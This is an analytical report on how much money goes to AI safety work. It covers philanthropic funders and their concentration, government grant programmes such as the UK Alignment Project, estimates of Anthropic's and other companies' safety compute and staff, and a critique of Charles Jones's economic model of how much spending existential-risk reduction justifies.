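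A list of funders can make the field look more diverse than it is. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to depend on Jaan Tallinn. In 2026 it ran its first round with a second funder, Moskovitz, who is paying $29 million of the $63 million while Tallinn pays the rest. Both men are also among the main backers of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving's share of the table's total falls from 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026, but much of the fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis reaching their soft targets.

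*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters for the research organisation's 2025 commitments. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Coefficient Giving's grant records, lists a single award to FAR.AI of $28.7 million over three years, dated September 2025. If the copy is accurate, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly all of the money. FAR.AI planned to use its new funding to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, so many of those jobs would be at risk if Coefficient Giving did not renew its grant.

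Few people decide where the money goes. Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that if the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually sits in an account for another year. A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five existing organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

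Muehlhauser answered that such an organisation may want money from other sources, which is scarcer, or may have uses for the money that fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. In other cases his staff had no time to investigate the request. His answer is plausible, but it also means that an organisation can do good work and remain short of money because one funder has not had time to assess its request.

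Advisers overlap as well. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. FAR.AI, which receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, belongs to a panel that gives the fund non-binding opinions on disputed grants. Experts without such ties are hard to find in a small field, but the ties make it more likely that several funders will overlook the same project for the same reason.

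Private donors can also change their minds quickly. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant three days after announcing it, because it objected to the recipient's public statements. The fund had already paid the same person an earlier, faster grant. The FTX collapse showed how much damage a large donor's sudden withdrawal can do.

### The value of AI company shares

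Much of the money funders expect in the next few years depends on the share prices of AI companies, as the OpenAI Foundation's wealth already does. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to go public, which would let many of their employees and investors sell shares and donate some of the proceeds. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two offerings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

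Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of those assets each year, they would give about $40 billion annually to all causes. If 2 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $800 million a year, roughly twice what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. This would happen only if both companies completed their offerings at the expected prices and the donors kept to their intentions. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient Giving, because the donors are many separate individuals.

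Some funders are already spending based on this forecast. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives an example from outside AI safety: Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for the charity evaluator GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving described the increase as a one-off surge and gave expected growth in future funding as one reason for it. If the new money doesn't come, organisations that grew in anticipation of it may have to shrink.

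New donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but many of them would hold shares in the same two companies. A fall in AI share prices would reduce their fortunes together, so ten such donors offer less protection against a crash than two whose wealth comes from unrelated industries.

Shares also create a conflict of interest, because a foundation that owns part of an AI company loses money if it funds research or policy work that slows the company down. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees for similar reasons. Coefficient Giving, which sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures would donate the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This keeps its own policy grants separate from any gain on those investments, but a donor who works at an AI company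 and holds its shares still has a conflict.

### Government institutes and research grants

An estimate of government spending should separate research grants from the running costs of government institutes. Institute staff may spend part of their time on research and the rest testing models for the government or advising ministers. Counting an institute's whole budget as research spending would overstate the total, while counting only its grants would leave out the research its own staff do.

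The UK AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, according to The Alignment Project's website. At an illustrative £150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost at least £15 million a year. Over two years, that would exceed the Alignment Project's £27 million in grants, which companies and foundations helped fund.

Berger told Smith that government institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere have had trouble keeping such staff, and he argued that philanthropy should build up expertise that regulators could later hire. He runs a foundation that does this, so he is not a neutral source, but the salaries at AI companies make the retention problem plausible.

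In the United States, the AI Forge programme supports university research on interpretability, control, robustness and ways to assure that a system is safe. The National Science Foundation runs it with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and they work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's body for testing AI models. Awards in the second cycle are about $1.5 million for one year. Each is larger than the usual maximum in the Alignment Project and more than seven times the illustrative $200,000 cost of a full-time researcher.

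Canada funds outside research through CIFAR, a research organisation supported by several Canadian governments, as well as foundations and companies. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that each receive $165,000 for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars. The total is $660,000 for the first year, or $1.32 million over two years if CIFAR extends all four. In one project, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta plans to study failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal, by adapting statistical methods that other fields use to estimate the chance of rare events. These four projects bring the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR to sixteen.

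Some funding calls combine public and private money. In 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm and the Cooperative AI Foundation in offering up to $10 million in total for research on safety when many AI systems interact.

Gifts of computing power are hard to count. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA pledged compute that it valued at $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That would be $50 million a year, more than the entire Alignment Project, which is worth about $36 million. But the compute may cost NVIDIA much less to provide than its stated value. Manifund leaves the pledge out of its table.

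### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropic funders. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced at the time that the funders planned to direct up to $20 million to the research. More backers later added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million by the time the institute announced the first awards.

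The £27 million includes money from companies and foundations, so it does not measure government spending alone. Besides large backers such as OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, the contributors include CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. Most individual contributions are not public, so the taxpayer's share is unclear.

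UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants, roughly one in 13 of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Recipients could also get cloud computing, credits for using AI models and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

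Funding the 41 proposals that were shortlisted but rejected would have cost about £18 million more at the average grant size. That figure is a better guide to unmet demand than the total number of applications, because the 740 rejected projects were not necessarily all good. The institute judged applications on relevance and feasibility as well as quality, and some applicants probably knew little about alignment.

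The grants brought in people from outside the usual AI safety organisations. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules shape the behaviour of people with their own interests. Among other things, they are studying how an AI system's behaviour changes if its designers can choose what it remembers and what it forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Developers usually cannot predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on, and the pair are investigating whether a more predictable method would let developers steer training towards safer solutions.

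OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund and almost half of the money added after the launch. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) states that this money did not influence the selection process and let the project fund more proposals that experts had already vetted. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. The published totals are not enough to determine how many of those would have gone unfunded without OpenAI, because other backers might have filled the gap.

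When UK AISI announced the Alignment Project awards, it promised to open a second round in the summer of 2026. According to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely that year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An estimate for 2026 should therefore not assume another £27 million.

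## What AI companies spend on safety, and how it compares with their other spending

No leading AI company appears to publish a yearly safety budget. The closest figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. That share would be worth roughly $700 million a year, based on a press estimate of Anthropic's research compute. This is more than the thirteen private funders together gave to AI safety in 2025, but the estimate relies on data from a single week and on how Anthropic classified its own projects.

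### What the companies disclose

| Company | Published safety budget or share of compute | Safety researchers in 2025, counted by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of AI research compute, one week | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | None apparent | 30 |
| OpenAI | None current | 15 |
| Meta | None apparent | 5 |
| xAI | None apparent | no figure |

Only the Anthropic percentage comes from the company itself. Outsiders estimated the numbers of researchers, in full-time equivalents, from public web pages. Meta's number covers only its superintelligence safety team. OpenAI promised in 2023 to use 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then for safety, but it does not seem to publish the current share.

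Company accounts reveal little about safety spending. Anthropic filed a public prospectus on 26 October 2026 because it plans to sell shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's main costs are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Most safety work presumably falls under research and development, alongside other work. OpenAI has filed its own prospectus confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it will not go public this year. Alphabet and Meta publish accounts for whole groups of businesses, which don't show the cost of a team of a few dozen people.

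Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty could support either a large or a small safety budget.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's filing played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He may be right about the tone, but lawyers and bankers write a prospectus to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so its tone is poor evidence of how much Anthropic spends on safety.

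### What the 6 per cent covers

Anthropic published the 6 per cent figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post proposes that AI companies measure how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company, but no one has independently checked the figure yet.

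News reports disagree about what Anthropic measured. Reuters reporter Aditya Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, wrote that safety received about 6 per cent of research compute overall and 12 per cent of the compute for research carried out by AI. Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the sample to 13–20 July and gives 12 per cent as the share of research compute that AI-driven research used for any purpose.

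Reuters and Bloomberg are the stronger sources, but the EconoTimes reading is possible. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed two limits, one reserving compute for safety and the other capping the share available to AI research agents. A company interested in both would want to know both shares. All three accounts include the 6 per cent figure, so it is the safer number to use.

The value of the 6 per cent also depends on what it is a share of. Bloomberg's phrase "computing resources" could mean all of Anthropic's compute, including the machines that answer customers, while Reuters and EconoTimes both limit the figure to research. Six per cent of all compute would be worth about 50 per cent more money than 6 per cent of research compute.

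Anthropic called its 6 per cent estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, 2026), a proposal for checking how AI companies use their machines, uses a stricter rule, under which compute counts as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability. Suppose a project to make a model more honest also makes it slightly better at following instructions. Anthropic could count the project as safety work because safety is the larger effect, but under the stricter rule it would be capability research. By that definition, which is also reasonable, the 6 per cent may be too high.

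Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research and 4 per cent for other research. Other research is therefore about 6 per cent of the two combined. This matches Anthropic's figure but doesn't confirm it, because the company's numbers are invented. The company also uses 4 per cent of its compute for classifiers that detect misuse by customers. If it counted those as safety, it could truthfully report twice as much safety compute.

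One week is also a short sample. Companies train large models in runs that can occupy much of their hardware for weeks. If such a run was under way in mid-July and Anthropic counted it as research, safety's share would be smaller than in a week without one, even if the safety teams used the same amount of hardware in both.

### Turning the share into dollars

Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute and infrastructure for training, research and its own use of Claude, its AI model. The estimate starts with the company's total compute and infrastructure spending of $8.95 billion, then subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude.

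Six per cent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million for the half-year, or $712 million a year at the same rate. The figure could be much lower, since some of the $5.93 billion may have gone to uses Anthropic doesn't count as AI research, such as office staff using Claude. If only half counted as research, safety spending was about $356 million a year. The annual figure could also be higher, because the company's compute bill is growing quickly. The bill for the first six months of 2026 was already larger than the $7.3 billion for all of 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

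If the share spent on safety holds, Anthropic's safety spending will rise with its compute purchases. Tom's Hardware estimated that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. If two-thirds of that goes to research, as in the first half of 2026, 6 per cent of the research portion is about $4 billion a year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) points out that some of the agreements are conditional, so the final bill could be smaller. Even half of the $4 billion would exceed what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

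### Why a company total is hard to define

The dollar figures above value compute at what Anthropic pays for it. But the company runs its machines as a single shared pool and told investors that customers want more compute than it has, so the machines that run safety experiments could have earned money instead. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $6.84 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, the safety teams' $356 million of compute would have brought in about $2.4 billion if Anthropic could have sold it.

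That is an upper limit, because the extra customers might have paid less and chips set up for research are not always suitable for serving customers. Capability research also forgoes sales, so valuing compute by lost sales raises the figures for both kinds of research and leaves the 6 per cent unchanged. But the lost sales explain why a safety team can find it harder to get compute than money. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, enough to pay for almost any number of researchers, but it could not quickly buy all the compute its staff and customers wanted.

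It is also hard to separate safety research from routine operation. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens each action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion screening decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. This screening may well prevent serious harm, but it also lets Anthropic use agents to build more capable models with less risk of an accident, so part of the cost belongs to capability research. Developing a better screening method would count as safety research under most definitions, while running the existing one a billion times a month is closer to an operating expense.

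Security spending raises a similar problem, since a company would pay for most of it anyway to protect its weights. Delay is a cost of safety that no budget records. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The postponement may have cost the company more in lost time and sales than it pays its safety researchers, but an estimate based on staff and compute would omit it.

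Even the cost of salaries is hard to estimate when staff are paid partly in company shares. Suppose a researcher joins on $300,000 in cash and $400,000 in shares a year, and the share price then triples. The shares are now worth $1.2 million, but under American accounting rules the company normally keeps recording them at their value when granted. An estimator could therefore put the cost of her work at $700,000 or $1.5 million, depending on which value they use. The difference is probably large at Anthropic, whose shares have risen steeply. People familiar with its share offering told reporters that they expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

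Outsiders who want to enforce a minimum share of compute for safety have proposed two ways to deal with the difficulty of classifying how compute is used. Dean and Larsen would have each company log every job its machines run, sort the jobs using a mixture of AI and human judgement, and publish the shares along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. An auditor would then check the records. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, the error could be as large as the whole safety share.

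The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule that would avoid judging each project. A company could use its reserved safety compute for anything if it published all the resulting code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Few companies would want to give competitors valuable capability research, so they would have a reason to keep it out of the reserved share. The rule would be simpler to audit, but the exceptions would need care because some safety work, such as a new way to break a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish.

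### A current headcount estimate

Another way to estimate a company's total safety spending is to count its safety researchers. Outside counts for 2025 add up to 90 people across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, which is probably too low. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, so a count of 40 there would mean about three people per team. If each team had 5 to 15 people, Anthropic alone would have 65 to 195.

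The low case below uses the outside counts. The middle and high cases use assumed sizes of 10 and 15 people for each Anthropic team, and raise the other three companies' numbers in the same proportion. The costs per person are also assumptions, based on the $600,000 that McAleese used for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and adjusted for higher pay since then. They include salaries, shares and ordinary overheads, but not compute for experiments.

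| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 130 | 195 |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 50 | 160 | 245 |
| All four companies | 90 | 290 | 440 |
| Cost per person | $600,000 | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Yearly staff cost | $54 million | $290 million | $660 million |

The middle estimate is about $290 million a year, with a range of $54 million to $660 million. The range is wide mostly because the team sizes are uncertain. The weakest step is the correction for the other three companies, which assumes that outside counts miss the same proportion of staff at every company. That assumption may not hold. The estimate excludes xAI, for which there is no figure, and the people who refine models after their first training.

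McAleese's 2023 estimate for four companies was $32 million, a ninth of this middle figure. Spending has surely grown since then, but part of the difference comes from assuming larger teams and higher costs, so the ratio doesn't measure growth.

Compute affects the estimate more than any of these assumptions. If 130 safety researchers at Anthropic share $712 million of compute a year, each uses about $5.5 million, several times what the company pays them. McAleese suspected that his method undercounted company compute, and if compute spending is this large, the method would miss most of what the leading companies now spend on safety.

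Anthropic's safety compute and the four companies' safety staff together cost about $1 billion a year. The estimate ranges from $410 million, using the lower compute figure of $356 million and the low staff cost, to about $1.4 billion, using $712 million and the high staff cost. These totals exclude safety compute at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, because no current figure seems to be public. Their safety researchers certainly use some, so $1 billion is more likely to be too low than too high.

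### How the denominator changes the ratio

The same safety spending can look large or tiny depending on what it is compared with. Anthropic is the only company with enough published figures to show this. The table uses the estimate of $356 million for its safety compute in the first half of 2026 and excludes staff costs.

| Compared with | Amount, first half of 2026 | Safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
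| Compute for training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6.0% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 4.0% |
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |
| All operating costs | $16.98 billion | 2.1% |

Including half a year's pay for 130 researchers would raise the share of revenue to about 2.6 per cent.

Safety's share of research compute is the best measure of a company's research priorities, because giving a machine to one research team takes it from another. Revenue mostly reflects how well the product sells. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its estimated compute for research and internal use grew about fivefold. If safety had received 6 per cent of that compute in both periods, spending on safety compute would have risen from $72 million to $356 million but fallen from 6.2 per cent to 2.2 per cent of revenue.

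Profit would be an even worse basis. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because of an accounting charge that arose when the company became more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million. Mowshowitz still calls the company profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. A promise to spend a share of profit on safety would have required nothing if profit meant net or operating income.

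### Capital spending by the largest technology companies

Comparisons with the whole AI industry often use capital spending, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. After the first-quarter results of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the Financial Times added up their plans for 2026 and reached about $725 billion, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion of 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the total is now higher.

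The estimated $1 billion that companies spend on safety work is 0.14 per cent of the $725 billion capital spending figure. If later revisions raised capital spending to $800 billion, the share would be 0.13 per cent. Uncertainty about the safety figure matters far more, because its range of $410 million to $1.4 billion gives shares from 0.06 to 0.19 per cent.

But the two sums describe different companies. Most of the estimated safety spending is at Anthropic, whose own purchases are not in the $725 billion, although it rents machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Only Google, through DeepMind, and Meta are counted in both sums. The middle estimate is that they employ about 115 safety researchers between them, at a cost of $115 million, which is 0.016 per cent of the four companies' capital spending. That figure leaves out the cost of computing for safety research, so it is too low,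 but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

Capital spending also covers much more than AI research. The four companies use their data centres for search, advertising, video and ordinary cloud services, and they rent many of the machines to other firms. Data centres last for years, so their purchase price is not directly comparable with annual salaries. If the assets lasted five years on average, $725 billion of purchases would correspond to about $145 billion a year, and every percentage above would be five times as large. Estimates of safety's share as different as 6 per cent and a seventh of 1 per cent may therefore cover largely the same work.

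Capital spending is more useful for following a trend, provided that the definitions stay the same. The thirteen private funders' $566 million in 2025 equalled 0.14 per cent of the four companies' capital spending that year. The $1.85 billion the funders expect for 2026 equals 0.26 per cent of the companies' spring plans for capital spending that year. If the funders meet their forecasts, philanthropy for AI safety will have grown faster than the companies' capital spending, though from a very small base.

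### The claim that the US spends $1–2 billion a year

Some advocates of much larger safety budgets say the United States spends roughly $1–2 billion a year on AI safety. They do not break the figure down by funder or activity, so testing it requires estimating each part and adding them up.

The thirteen funders gave $566 million in 2025, of which perhaps $220 million went to technical research. The middle headcount estimate adds $290 million for company staff. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute that year. If 60 per cent of that went to research, and safety received 6 per cent of the research share, Anthropic spent about $260 million on safety compute. This is the least certain figure because neither percentage is known for the whole of 2025.

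Together these come to about $1.1 billion counting all philanthropic giving, or $770 million counting only the technical part. An American total should exclude the portion that pays people outside the United States, including Google DeepMind's staff in London, and add safety compute at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, university salaries and money from smaller donors.

The claim is therefore about right in scale if AI safety includes policy work, training programmes and the compute that companies use. It is probably too high for technical research alone in 2025, and much too high for alignment research. It is also misleading if "the US" is read as the American government, because all the money in the rebuilt total comes from private companies and donors. A government programme the size of the National Science Foundation's earlier one would add only about 1 per cent.

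### Outside safety groups and the laboratories

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the industry, compares the budgets of outside safety groups with AI labs' spending. The result of such a comparison depends on the year and on whether it covers one group or all of them.

Anthropic spent an average of $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026, up from $20 million a day in 2025. Redwood Research, one of the best-funded outside safety groups, has a grant of more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year. One year of that grant would cover less than a day of Anthropic's compute at the 2026 rate, or nearly two days at the 2025 rate.

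Private funders gave outside groups about $220 million for technical safety research in 2025. That would have covered Anthropic's compute bill for 11 days at that year's rate, or for four and a half days at the rate of early 2026. Larger laboratories may well spend more per day, in which case the same money would cover fewer days.

A commitment of $2 million a year would pay for about one hour of Anthropic's compute at the 2026 rate, or for two safety researchers at the middle cost assumed above, excluding the cost of their experiments.

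## How much economic models say should be spent

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) concluded that the United States could usually justify spending at least 1 per cent of its GDP each year on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. That is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), almost 300 times the $1.1 billion estimated above for private spending in 2025.

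Jones's result depends mostly on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. His detailed figures also seem to count only a tenth of the cost of the spending. With the full cost included, his main assumptions justify large spending if the risk is 5 per cent or more, but none if it is 1 per cent.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments routinely put a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a little more safety, not what a person would accept to die. American agencies use about $10 million or more when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

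Jones applies the same price to AI. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 20 years, people could spread that amount over the 20 years and pay $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP. Jones rounds this to 5 per cent.

The calculation puts no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this is unnecessary, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. They add that an argument based on the far future would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments could not use it.

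But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and it doesn't show what removing it would cost. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) doesn't estimate that cost either. It compares a future with dangerous AI to one in which people give up part of their consumption every year forever and the danger disappears. It finds that giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption would be worthwhile, even with risk estimates as low as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. That is the most people should pay to remove the danger completely, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

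### Jones's model

Jones's full model includes the missing step from spending to lower risk. A typical person divides an income between consumption, *c*, and spending to reduce the risk, *x*. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction at that level of spending, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The person should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by improving the chance of survival as it would have done as consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three numbers:

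s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The share of income to spend is *s*, and the remaining risk is δ. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of a life divided by a year's consumption is *v*, which is about 180 if a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year.

Jones first tries an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, which he considers cautious. At that elasticity, a 1 per cent rise in spending would lower the risk to 0.9999 per cent. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 per cent by 180 gives 1.8 per cent of GDP. He calls the elasticity plausible and the risk a reasonable benchmark, but he estimates neither from data.

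The elasticity should change as spending grows, so Jones then specifies how risk responds to each level of spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 per cent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75 per cent. Returns diminish, so a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625 per cent.

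The simple $100,000 estimate falls in several steps. A 40-year-old will have 30 years left to live, rather than 40, when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million. After discounting, this equals about 120 years of consumption. Eliminating a 1 per cent risk is therefore worth 1.2 years of consumption, and eliminating the half that can be removed is worth 0.6 years. A rough formula that also allows for the limited effect of spending gives 40 per cent of GDP. The exact solution is lower, at 15.8 per cent a year, because giving up each further dollar of consumption hurts people more and each further dollar of spending removes less risk.

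| Change from Jones's main case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |
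| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. The average rose to 18.4 per cent when he gave some weight to future people, and to 20.7 per cent when he let the risk go as high as 10 per cent.

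Later versions keep these main results. Jones repeated the 8 per cent average in slides from August 2025 and still says in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most cases.

### When the best spending is nothing

The best level of spending was zero in 33.1 per cent of the simulations and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent fell in between. The average was 8.1 per cent of GDP across all simulations, and about 12 per cent across those where the best level was above zero.

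In Jones's function the first dollar removes more risk than any later one, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, none is. To test whether it is, Jones multiplies the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove by the number of years in the period, then by the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. If the result is below one, the best amount to spend is zero. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the risk is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

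As spending becomes more effective, the optimal amount rises and then falls. With the other main assumptions unchanged, it is zero until spending a year's GDP would remove about 15 per cent of the removable risk. If that spending would remove 20 per cent, the optimal amount is already 7.2 per cent of GDP. At 80 per cent, the optimal amount is lower than in the main case, because most of the removable risk can be removed cheaply.

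### The missing nine years of cost

The 15.8 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's own simple calculation. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Even eliminating the risk would be worth only $100,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 paper. Jones counts the effect of ten years of spending but compares the value of a life with one year's consumption, so he counts only one year of sacrifice. Including the other nine years has the same effect in his equation as dividing the risk by ten. The main case then scores 0.3 instead of 3 and fails his test, and the best level of spending for a 1 per cent risk is zero.

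Jones's figures still apply to higher risks. With the full cost included, the 8.3 per cent of GDP that he gives for a risk of 0.5 per cent is right for a risk of 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent of GDP is right for a risk of 10 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who accepts the survey could still defend spending several per cent of GDP. But the simulations behind the 8.1 per cent average only cover risks up to 2 per cent, so the right amount to spend would probably be zero in most of them.

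The survey only weakly supports a ten-year model, because its estimates are not limited to the next decade. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also quotes critics who think the survey's questions assume that AI is an existential threat. He adds that people tend to misjudge small probabilities.

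### How much a dollar has to achieve

A break-even calculation avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require an estimate of the risk or Jones's function. The lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $100 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about one in 34,000. The threshold is about one in 3.4 million for $1 billion, and one in 1.7 billion for a $2 million commitment.

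Jones says in his August slides that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, is straightforward to justify, but his main assumptions don't support this. If spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, the first $100 billion lowers it by about 0.001 points, a third of what is needed for the benefit to match the cost. But nobody knows how much spending a year's GDP would lower the risk, and the first few billion could easily be hundreds of times more effective per dollar than spending in the trillions. If $100 billion cut a 1 per cent risk to 0.9 per cent, the benefit would be 34 times the cost.

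The thresholds are so low that large spending could be justified even if it had little success. Researchers cannot test whether a programme has changed the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million, so supporters and critics must both rely on indirect evidence, such as whether funding produces useful research and whether developers adopt it.

### Objections to the models

In the comments on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000), one reader asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar, pointing out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Jones's function assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. If some safety research speeds up dangerous capabilities, that harm cancels part of the benefit, and the net benefit could be too small to justify any spending.

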